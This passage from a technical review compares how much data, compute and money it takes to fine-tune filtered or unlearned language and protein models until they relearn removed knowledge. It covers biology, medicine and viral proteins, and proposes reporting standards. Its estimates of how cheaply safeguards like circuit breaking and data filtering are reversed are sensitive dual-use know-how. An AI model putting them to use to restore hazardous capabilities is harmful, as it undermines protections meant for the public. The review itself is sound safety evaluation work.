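Guessable facts cause a different problem. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose typical or random aeroplane pictures as the forget set, the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly before any attack, because it had learned from other pictures what an aeroplane looks like. The unlearned models also scored close to 100%, so the test couldn't distinguish them from the retrained model, and the researchers concentrated on unusual pictures. TOFU has a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues note that many of its questions need only a yes or no, so a model that knows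 nothing gets half of them right by guessing. Counting a fact as known when the model answers just one of several rewordings correctly would make this worse.

A never-exposed model can reveal both problems. If it scores well before the attack, the facts are guessable, and if its score rises during the attack, it is learning them from the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the second effect when they added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the attack. The retrained model got slightly better at the others, presumably because unusual aeroplanes share some features. This didn't happen when the forget set contained unusual pictures from all ten classes.

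For a broad skill, there may be no independent held-out items. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next. The same is true of Korean in the distillation experiment by Lee and colleagues, because any substantial amount of Korean text teaches a model something about all other Korean text. The tester therefore cannot prevent the attack from teaching the model new knowledge, and needs a never-exposed model to measure how much it taught.

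## Counting the attacker's data, steps and compute

A longer attack teaches a model more, so a relearning result means little unless the tester reports the attack's size. Studies report size in examples, tokens, steps, operations, chip-hours or money, and the same attack can look large in one unit and tiny in another.

Within one study, the unit often makes no difference to the relearning ratio. If both models have the same number of weights and the tester attacks them with the same batch size, steps, tokens and operations all rise in proportion. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the RMU model's ratio to the weakly filtered model is 0.15 in any of these units. But the ratio doesn't show whether an attacker has the resources for the attack, or help readers compare attacks from different studies.

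### Examples, tokens and steps

The number of unique examples shows how much material the attacker had to collect, but not how long each example was or how often the attacker reused it. O'Brien and colleagues compared the fine-tuning attacks in eleven studies, including their own. By their figures, Deeb and Roger used up to 628 examples and 1,570 steps, with four examples per step. That comes to 6,280 presentations, or ten passes over the same examples.

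An example can also range from a one-line question to several pages of a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with 24,453 papers but counted 80,000 examples, presumably because they cut long papers into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, the most their models could process at once.

A total token count combines the length of the text with how often it was repeated. The 305 million tokens in that attack came from two passes over the papers, so only about half were distinct. The total may also include text from outside the forget domain. Shilov and colleagues mixed equal amounts of biology and other text, so giving their strictly filtered model the 92 million biology tokens it needed meant training on about 184 million tokens. The smaller figure is relevant to how much data an attacker must collect, and the larger one to how much compute the attack takes.

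A number of steps means little without the batch size. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples per step. The first attack therefore processed at most 3,000 examples and the second up to 64,000, even though the first had the higher maximum number of steps.

The training budget used in a test can exceed the amount of training needed for relearning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some testers trained for much longer than a successful attack required, so their comparison shows how long testers trained rather than how long the models resisted relearning.

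### The *Deep Ignorance* attack

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* was the longest of the eleven. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens, of which the first 500 billion were web text and the last 50 billion were a mixture with more scientific papers and instructions. The unmodified model trained on all of this data. The strong filter dropped every document that their word list flagged. The weak filter did the same with the web text, but in the final mixture it dropped only flagged documents that the classifier also rejected, which removed 4.96% of the mixture's documents instead of 9.36%. They trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining data, so that all models had the same amount of training.

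They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the finished, unmodified model. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weights at several layers. On forget-domain text, the weights push the activations in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can't use them. On other text, the weights leave the activations unchanged. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to draw out unwanted answers and trains the model to resist.

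Before the attack, the unmodified model scored about 43% on the 868 biology questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts. The strongly filtered model scored 35% and the weakly filtered one 34%. In a harder test, where the models rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the unmodified model scored 36%, and the filtered models scored 24% and 27%, about the level of guessing. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the first test and slightly worse on the second.

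O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about the forget domain for up to 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The papers included those that experts had used to write the test questions, so the attack was well targeted.

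The models with circuit breaking returned to the unmodified model's level after a small part of the attack. The filtered models also improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report in a blog post about the study that these models were still noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. The filtered models therefore need more than 305 million tokens to relearn, and the result gives no upper limit. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering has an advantage of more than an order of magnitude over the post-training methods. If a filtered model stands in for the never-exposed one, circuit breaking has a relearning ratio below 0.1.

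The recovery threshold was modest, though. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unmodified model only until it answered half of the full set of biology questions correctly. On the shortcut-resistant questions, the unmodified model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open model of similar size, scored 65%. An attacker who reaches the threshold therefore has a model that is worse at answering biology questions than one anyone can download.

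A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed biology exams, so it had less practice with multiple-choice questions. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens, after removing any that their word list flagged. The unmodified model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the weakly filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it. If an attacker's data include exam questions, a rise of about two points in a relearning curve may come from practice with the format.

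### Operations, chip time and money

Counting arithmetic operations allows comparisons between models of different sizes. A common estimate for the operations $C$ needed to train a model with $P$ weights on $D$ tokens is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out the update. For the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

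$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

and for pretraining

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

The attack therefore took about 0.055% as much compute as pretraining. This percentage is also the attack's tokens as a share of the pretraining tokens, because the factor of six and the number of weights cancel.

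The formula is an approximation. O'Brien and colleagues measured $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations for pretraining, more than the formula gives, mainly because they saved memory by computing some intermediate results twice. One attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, and one pretraining run took about 15,600 chip-hours on the similar H100. The attack therefore used 0.22% as much chip time as pretraining, four times its share of the operations. Fine-tuning with small batches probably used the chips less efficiently, and the 17 hours may include time spent on testing.

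At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the attack would cost about $100 and the pretraining run about $47,000. Prices change, so chip-hours and the type of chip are more useful to later readers than dollar amounts.

An attack's share of pretraining compute can mislead too. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained their models on 15 trillion tokens, as the developers of Apertus did, the same attack would have been only 0.002% of pretraining but would have needed just as much compute. The attack on the strictly filtered Wikipedia model came to about 5% of pretraining, counting both the biology and the other text. Yet it needed only about a forty-fifth as many operations as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, because the model and its corpus were so much smaller. The share shows how much compute an attacker saves by starting from the released model instead of training a new one, but whether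 the attacker can carry out the attack depends on the total compute it needs.

### The search for good settings

Measurements of relearning effort usually describe the best run, but the attacker may need many runs to find it. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates for 500 steps each, so each of their 500-step curves took 5,000 steps to produce. An attacker who starts without experience needs more effort than the best run alone, while one who can copy settings that worked on a similar model needs less than all the runs combined.

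Trying too few attack settings makes a model look more resistant than it is. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) attacked language models that lacked medical knowledge. For each model, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that reached the threshold soonest. They also checked that the next lower and next higher rates were slower or failed to reach it, which is good evidence that the best rate lay within the range they searched.

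The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the token count. A filtered model with 113 million weights needed 0.13 million tokens when Glarou and Jaggi used the Muon optimizer for both pretraining and the attack, and 0.27 million when they used the more common AdamW for both. A tester who compares an unlearned model from one setting with a filtered model from the other could be wrong by a factor of two.

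O'Brien and colleagues averaged the results of their four attacks on each model. The average is less affected by chance than the best run, but it understates the strongest attack. They acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover, and that other attacks may work better.

### The difficulty of getting the text

O'Brien and colleagues say that resistance to 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues found in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) that defences that hold up in a short test can erode when the attacker keeps training.

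O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting suitable training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take much expert time. This is a loose estimate. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers among the WMDP texts came from PubMed, a public database. But WMDP covers only fairly harmless proxy knowledge, and assembling truly dangerous material may take much rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody knows well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effect in an attack. As a precaution, they did not release the documents that their filters removed.

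Even so, the data would cost far more than the $100 or so of chip time. A tester who reports only compute may leave out the attacker's largest expense.

The best evidence that data matters is a fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran with WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles that anyone can download. They used the same settings and number of steps as in the attack with biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve. Circuit breaking therefore fails even against an attacker who has no forget-domain data, while an attacker targeting the filtered models at least needs to find some.

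An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train the model, only to put them in the prompt, and counts of training steps or tokens don't cover this route. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

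### Why filtered models relearn at such different costs

The attacks on filtered models vary enormously in size as a share of pretraining tokens. The table counts only forget-domain tokens and includes the RMU model for comparison.

| Model under attack | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Forget-domain tokens in attack | Share of pretraining tokens | Reached unmodified level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
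| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | 254 million | 3.7 billion | 92 million | 2.5% | Yes |
| Shilov and colleagues, RMU | 254 million | 3.7 billion | 13 million | 0.35% | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues, both filters | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.055% | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter | 1.03 billion | about 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Yes |

The strictly filtered Wikipedia model and the filtered medical model both reached their unmodified model's level, but their shares differ by a factor of about 5,000. The difference is about 900-fold in tokens and about 140-fold in steps. It is smaller in steps because Glarou and Jaggi used much smaller batches and their filtered model crossed the threshold after two or three steps.

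Filtering alone can hardly explain such a large difference. Nobody has run both attacks on the same model, so any explanation is an inference. But the two experiments differ in several ways that probably matter.

The most likely cause is the text used for the test. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages, attacked them with PubMed papers and set the threshold at the unmodified model's loss on other PubMed papers. A model can lower this loss by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. The filtered model also needed only a small drop in loss to reach the threshold, since its loss on PubMed before the attack was only about 0.2 nats above the unmodified model's.

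Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both pretraining and the test. Their filtered models had already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so most of the improvement had to come from learning biology. These models also started much further behind. The strictly filtered model had the same biology loss as an unfiltered model trained with about 4% of the compute.

Glarou and Jaggi provide strong evidence that the threshold matters. Their filtered model with 521 million weights fully caught up on the PubMed measure after 0.12 million tokens, but had made no progress on the right answers to medical questions. Its loss on those answers was 1.37 nats per token above the unmodified model's before the attack and 1.54 nats above it when the model reached the PubMed threshold. The two smaller filtered models showed the same pattern.

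This also resolves the apparent contradiction with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted relearning for about 3,000 times as many tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, which requires knowing particular facts. If Glarou and Jaggi had set their threshold on medical questions, their filtered models would have needed more training to reach it, though it is unclear how much more.

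Tuning probably explains a smaller part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest learning rate, while Shilov and colleagues describe no such search, so a better-tuned attack might have needed fewer than 350 steps. Shilov and colleagues also used large batches. Each step took about 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice as many as the filtered medical model needed for all its relearning. Because they checked only every 25 steps, the smallest total they could have recorded was about 6.5 million tokens.

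Model size seems to matter much less. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the data needed to attack the filtered models fell only from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens as the number of weights rose ninefold.

The amount of text the filter removed may help explain why the models in *Deep Ignorance* never caught up. If the documents dropped by the strong filter were of average length, it removed about 47 billion tokens, and the attack supplied less than 1% of that amount. The attack on the strictly filtered Wikipedia model, by contrast, supplied about two thirds of the corpus's biology. The comparison is rough because many of the documents the strong filter dropped had nothing to do with biological threats.

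A direct test would be to attack one filtered model with two kinds of forget-domain text, one similar to its pretraining data and one in an unfamiliar style, and to measure both its loss and its answers to questions. The tester would also attack the unmodified model. If that model's loss on the unfamiliar text falls as fast as the filtered model's, both are mostly learning style, and the unmodified model's loss before the attack is too easy a threshold.

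### What a study should report

Some published attacks can't be placed in a table like the one above. O'Brien and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described extensive fine-tuning attacks but gave no figures for the examples, batch size or steps. A reader who wants to compare attacks needs at least the following:

- the source of the attack text, the number of documents and distinct tokens, the number of passes over them, and whether they contain the answers to the test;
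- the steps, the tokens per step, and the share of those tokens that came from the forget domain;
- the number of weights and pretraining tokens, from which anyone can estimate the operations, as well as the chip-hours and type of chip;
- every setting tried, including those that failed, with the best run and the average shown separately;
- the recovery threshold, and the cost of reaching it on at least two measures, such as loss on new text and accuracy on questions;
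- the whole relearning curve for the unlearned, unmodified and never-exposed or filtered models, with "more than" before any cost that the attack was too short to measure.

The difficulty of getting the text is the hardest item to quantify. A tester can at least run the attack with different kinds and amounts of data, from freely available articles to expert-selected papers. If a tenth of the papers works nearly as well as all of them, the cost of collecting the full set is a poor estimate of what an attacker would have to spend.

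## When the never-exposed model itself learns quickly

An unlearned model that perfectly matches a never-exposed one can still be easy to attack, because the never-exposed model may learn the forget domain in a few hours.

Never-exposed models often learn quickly because they start with a lot of related knowledge. A language model trained without any virology has still learned English, statistics, general biology and the usual form of a scientific paper, so it only has to learn what virology adds. This is probably why the oracle in the distillation experiment by Lee and colleagues, which could already add and subtract, learned so much multiplication and division during the attack.

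### How much data related knowledge is worth

Researchers at OpenAI measured this kind of head start well before anyone used it to judge unlearning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python code from random weights. They pretrained others on English text first and then fine-tuned them on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size with random starting weights would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and found that it roughly follows

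$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constants fitted to the experiments on transfer from English to Python are $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

In one example, a model with 40 million weights was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and its earlier training on English was equivalent to about 1,000 times that much additional Python. (The formula gives nearer 500 for this case, so it is only a rough guide.) With ten times as many weights, the English training is equivalent to about 2.4 times as much Python as before. Because $\alpha$ is so small, getting the same increase from fine-tuning data would take about 100 times as much of it. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated to a model the size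 of GPT-3 and estimated that its English training alone would be equivalent to 370 million characters of Python, though they call this speculative.

The head start also depends on how close the two domains are. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. By the formula, the other languages multiply the effective data by about 11 when there is almost no Python to train on, and by about four when there are 300,000 characters of it. A developer who removes virology but keeps the rest of biology should expect the remaining biology to help in a similar way.

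A never-exposed model may also learn quickly because some of the excluded material slipped into its training data. Hernandez and colleagues worried that stray Python in their English text had inflated their results. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount equal to 0.3% of the text, so the researchers deliberately added 0.3% Python. If stray code had explained the earlier performance, the effective amount of Python would have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the head start came from English. A tester could run the same check on small models when a never-exposed baseline learns suspiciously fast.

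The formula has limits. It describes only transfer to Python, and it works only when fine-tuning data are scarce. With plenty of Python, the smallest pretrained models never caught up with models trained on Python alone, which suggests that earlier training can also get in the way. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion weights:

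$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on the new domain after pretraining on $p$ tokens and fine-tuning on an amount $f$ of new data, and $E$ is the lowest loss that any model could reach. The useful addition is the transfer gap, $G$, which stays the same however much pretraining the model gets. Only fine-tuning data can reduce its effect. If this formula is right, removing a forget domain protects best when its transfer gap from the retain domain is large. According to the study, another formula might fit better.

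### Removing medicine from language models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. Medicine was the forget domain, and biology was the closest part of the retain domain. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show those capabilities.

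The study compared three filters. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking keeps the page, and the model still processes the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes it.

The token classifier found at least one medical word in about 77% of documents, and in 37% of documents medical words made up more than a tenth of the text. Yet the document classifier marked only 18% of documents as medical, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. Document filtering therefore leaves a lot of medical text in the corpus and removes a lot of other text.

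At 1.8 billion weights, all the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine. Their written answers differed more than their exam scores. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model's answer gave contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model's answer also gave food as the source but included the wrong germs. The answer from the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

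### Pretraining compute at equal loss

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. It grew with model size for both methods.

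These figures describe how poor a model is at medicine before any attack. They don't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the resources. The figures are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an assumed but realistic exponent, dividing compute by 7,000 raises loss by only 56%.

The exact figure is also uncertain. When developers train every model on the same number of tokens per weight, compute grows with the square of model size, so one 7,000th of the largest model's compute corresponds to a model with about 22 million weights. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the estimate probably relies on extending the trend line beyond the data.

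### Relearning cost in the same models

To measure relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its medical loss matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. They tried several learning rates and kept the fastest run. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

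| Filtered model used as the baseline | Compute slowdown before the attack | Tokens to relearn (RMU = 1) | RMU's relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Loss masking | – | 3 | 0.33 |
| Token removal | over 7,000 | 13 | 0.08 |

Token removal is more than 200 times as effective as document filtering by the slowdown measure, but about nine times as effective by the relearning measure. A filtered model of this size lacks only medical knowledge, and everything else it learned helps it learn medicine.

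RMU's relearning ratio is 0.67 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model is used as the never-exposed baseline. The document-filtered model had trained on a lot of medical text that remained after filtering, so it probably learns too quickly and makes RMU look more resistant to relearning than it is. Removing tokens also slightly weakened the models in biology, so the token-filtered model may learn too slowly. The ratio for a true never-exposed model probably lies between the two.

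The threshold may also have made relearning look easier than it was. Rathi and Radford measured only the attacked models' loss on medical papers and did not test them on medical questions, so part of the recovery may have come from learning the papers' style.

A high loss before the attack did not predict resistance to relearning. The RMU model started with about three times the loss of the token-removal model, but much of the difference disappeared within a couple of steps. The filtered models improved more gradually.

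### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford found that larger models relearn with a smaller share of their pretraining compute, both with RMU and with all three filters. The share fell faster with RMU, so they expect filtering's advantage to grow as models get larger.

A falling share of pretraining compute doesn't necessarily mean that an attack takes less compute. Between their smallest and largest models, pretraining compute rose almost 900-fold, so the attacker's compute could have risen several hundredfold while its share fell. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the number of tokens needed to attack a filtered model hardly changed as model size rose ninefold, so the attack's share of pretraining compute fell about twelvefold while its number of operations rose about sevenfold. Whether larger filtered models count as harder to attack therefore depends on which measure one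 uses.

Rathi and Radford also warn that their trend in favour of filtering might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a forget domain from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful of documents in a user's prompt. They did not train a model large enough to test this.

### Removing viruses from protein models

The clearest measurements of how much training a filtered model needs to learn what was filtered out come from biology rather than language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model is trained to predict hidden letters in these strings, and in doing so learns patterns that help predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation.

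Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained never-exposed models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They wanted to test pretraining data filtering, a safeguard that developers of biological models already use. Some developers have cited it as a reason for releasing model weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

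The forget domain was viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all of them and similar proteins from other organisms, 4.8% of the collection in total. Each sequence was labeled with its organism, so deciding what to remove was much easier than with web pages. Every model, filtered or not, trained for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens. The filtered models are therefore unusually good stand-ins for never-exposed ones, although the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each.

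Before any attack, filtering did more damage to larger models' performance on viral proteins, as Rathi and Radford had found with medicine. The damage grew with model size because unfiltered models got better at viral proteins faster than filtered ones did. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

The filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins, also improved with size. In a test that compared predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, the average correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, and by 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered ones. So more than a third of the improvement came without any viral data, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). This is the kind of transfer that Hernandez and colleagues measured.

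Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. Models of every size recovered on both tests of relearning, meaning they reached the level of the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results for predicting hidden letters, the test that took more compute. The token counts are estimates from the number of operations, and the prices assume an H100 chip costs $4 per hour and runs at 34% of its maximum speed.

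| Weights | Operations for recovery (× 10¹⁸) | Tokens | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.13 billion | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 billion | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.9–1.05 billion | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |

The ranges reflect the gaps between checks. The cost rose steeply with model size but was under $80 for the largest model. Recovering the ability to predict mutations was cheaper, at $16–23 for that model.

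Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models did learn more from each step, but they also had to match much better unfiltered models. The second effect was stronger, so larger models needed more tokens, at least up to 650 million weights. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the token ranges overlap, so the clear rise in compute may come entirely from the extra operations larger models need per token.

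The recovery seems to have been thorough. After the researchers fine-tuned the recovered model and the unfiltered one on laboratory measurements, the two models' average correlations on held-out viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other. The attack slightly raised loss on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved viral performance.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The model had not been trained on viral proteins, so the improvement must have come from related knowledge. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

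These costs leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. They tested only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and cheaper attacks may exist. However, better predictions about viral proteins are not the same as an ability to cause harm, and nobody has a reliable way to infer the second from the first.

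### The result for Evo 2

A larger biological model also learned quickly. Evo 2 is an open DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson tested the version with 7 billion weights. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one H100, it predicted sequences of an excluded kind about as well as harmless sequences of a type it had trained on.

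That threshold is less informative than the one in the protein study because the test had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The attack may have recovered everything the filter removed, or only part of it. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same objection to another fine-tuning study of Evo 2.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson also found that a simple classifier could extract useful predictions about viruses from Evo 2's internal activations without any fine-tuning. They describe this as dangerous knowledge that was never truly gone. That reading would be natural for an unlearned model, but Evo 2's training data was filtered, so it had no earlier knowledge of the excluded viruses to keep unless the filter missed something. It more likely inferred these patterns from the genomes it did train on. The researchers add that the model's predictions remain too weak and unreliable for easy misuse.

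### Where the language and protein results agree

In both fields, filtering hurts larger models more before an attack, does little damage to distant subjects, and doesn't stop a determined attacker who has the right data. Rathi and Radford's filtered models and the protein models all reached the unfiltered level after a little training. The main exception is O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were still behind after an attack using about 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing that safeguard would cost less than $100, but this evidence suggests the recovery would be only partial.

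Relearning took a smaller share of pretraining in larger language models but a larger share in larger protein models, a result Maiwald and colleagues describe as contrary to the earlier finding. Much of the difference may come from how the two teams set up pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining tokens, roughly in proportion to their size, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number.

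As the models grew twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, the tokens needed to recover viral performance rose two- to fivefold. If pretraining had also grown twentyfold, recovery would have taken a smaller share of the pretraining tokens in the larger model, as it did for language models. This is a rough calculation, because longer pretraining would also have changed the models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the damage from filtering kept growing throughout training, so recovery after longer pretraining might have needed more tokens.

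Some of the difference is probably real. Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered language models needed slightly fewer tokens than their smaller ones. The language models started only a little behind on PubMed text and may have closed part of that gap by learning the text's style. The larger protein models started further behind, by about 0.4 nats for the model with 650 million weights.

### Relative and absolute resistance

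The relearning ratio measures relative resistance, which is how a model compares with one that never saw the forget domain. Absolute resistance is what the attack costs in tokens, operations or money. Rearranging the definition of the ratio connects them:

$$C_M(\tau) = R_M(\tau) \times C_N(\tau)$$

The cost of attacking a model is its relearning ratio times the cost of teaching a never-exposed model. Suppose a developer unlearns viral proteins from the largest protein model so well that the ratio is 1. This is complete success by the retraining standard, but undoing it would cost an attacker at most $79 in chip time. Raising that cost to $1 million would require a ratio over 12,000.

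Conversely, an attack can be expensive even when the ratio is low. If teaching a never-exposed model some subject costs $10 million, mostly for data that few people can get, an unlearned model with a ratio of 0.15 still costs $1.5 million to attack. The low ratio correctly shows that unlearning left much of the knowledge in the model, but most people still couldn't carry out the attack.

Absolute resistance also depends on whether the threshold changes with model size. In the protein study, each filtered model had to match an unfiltered model of its own size, so the threshold rose as the models grew. An attacker who needs a fixed level of ability may find a large model easier to use. At the smallest sizes, filtering had no clear effect on predictions about viral mutations, and filtered models improved as they grew. The largest filtered model is therefore probably better at this task than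 the smallest unfiltered one before anyone attacks it, and could meet a fixed threshold without any relearning.

If a never-exposed model learns the forget domain too quickly, more complete unlearning won't solve the problem, because even complete unlearning only raises the ratio to 1. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the models or to the data that an attacker would need. The remaining technical option is to make a model learn the forget domain more slowly than one that has never seen it.

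## Models that relearn more slowly than a never-exposed one

A never-exposed model learns the forget domain at a speed that depends on its ordinary training. Another model can learn it more slowly, so a relearning ratio can rise above 1. But a high ratio doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

A model that relearns more slowly than a never-exposed one can still contain the secret, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the model outputs its weight, and the secret it should forget is a number that is either +1 or −1. The never-exposed model has a weight of 0. The unlearning method has pushed the unlearned model's weight past 0, to −2 if the secret is +1 and to +2 if it is −1. If each training step removes a tenth of the remaining error, the never-exposed model comes within 0.1 of the secret after 22 steps and the unlearned model after 33, a ratio of 1.5. Yet anyone who knows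 how the method works can read the secret off the unlearned model's weight without any training.

Conversely, a model can contain no information about the right answers and still learn them in a single training step, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. How much information a model has kept and how fast it relearns are therefore separate properties, at least in principle.

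A ratio above 1 may mean that the developer has built an obstacle to learning the forget domain. It may also mean that the model is so damaged that it learns everything slowly, or that the attack's settings don't suit the model.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi designed their method, DETER, to obstruct relearning. They pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages, with medicine as the forget domain. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and they dropped the highest-ranked ones until they had removed 20% of the corpus's tokens. On a labelled test set, this cut removed 99% of the medical documents, though more than half of what it removed was not medical.

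Unlike ordinary filtering, DETER also uses the most medical of the dropped pages, equal to 5% of the corpus, as negative examples. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, it takes one step of gradient ascent on these pages, which raises the model's loss on them. The normal steps in between repair most of the harm to the model's performance on other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

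The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, averaged over three attack runs. Token filtering is the token-removal method that Rathi and Radford tested.

| Weights | Filtering | RMU after filtering | Token filtering | DETER | DETER's ratio to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
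| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

At the largest model size, DETER's ratio is about 20 when the document-filtered model is used as a proxy for the never-exposed one, and about 9 when the token-filtered model is used instead. Both ratios are well above 1 and grow with model size.

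The obstacle is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and training on them took 51 steps. If PubMed papers are about as long as those in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the attacker needs 300 to 400 of them. That earlier attack used about 1,000 times as many operations as this one.

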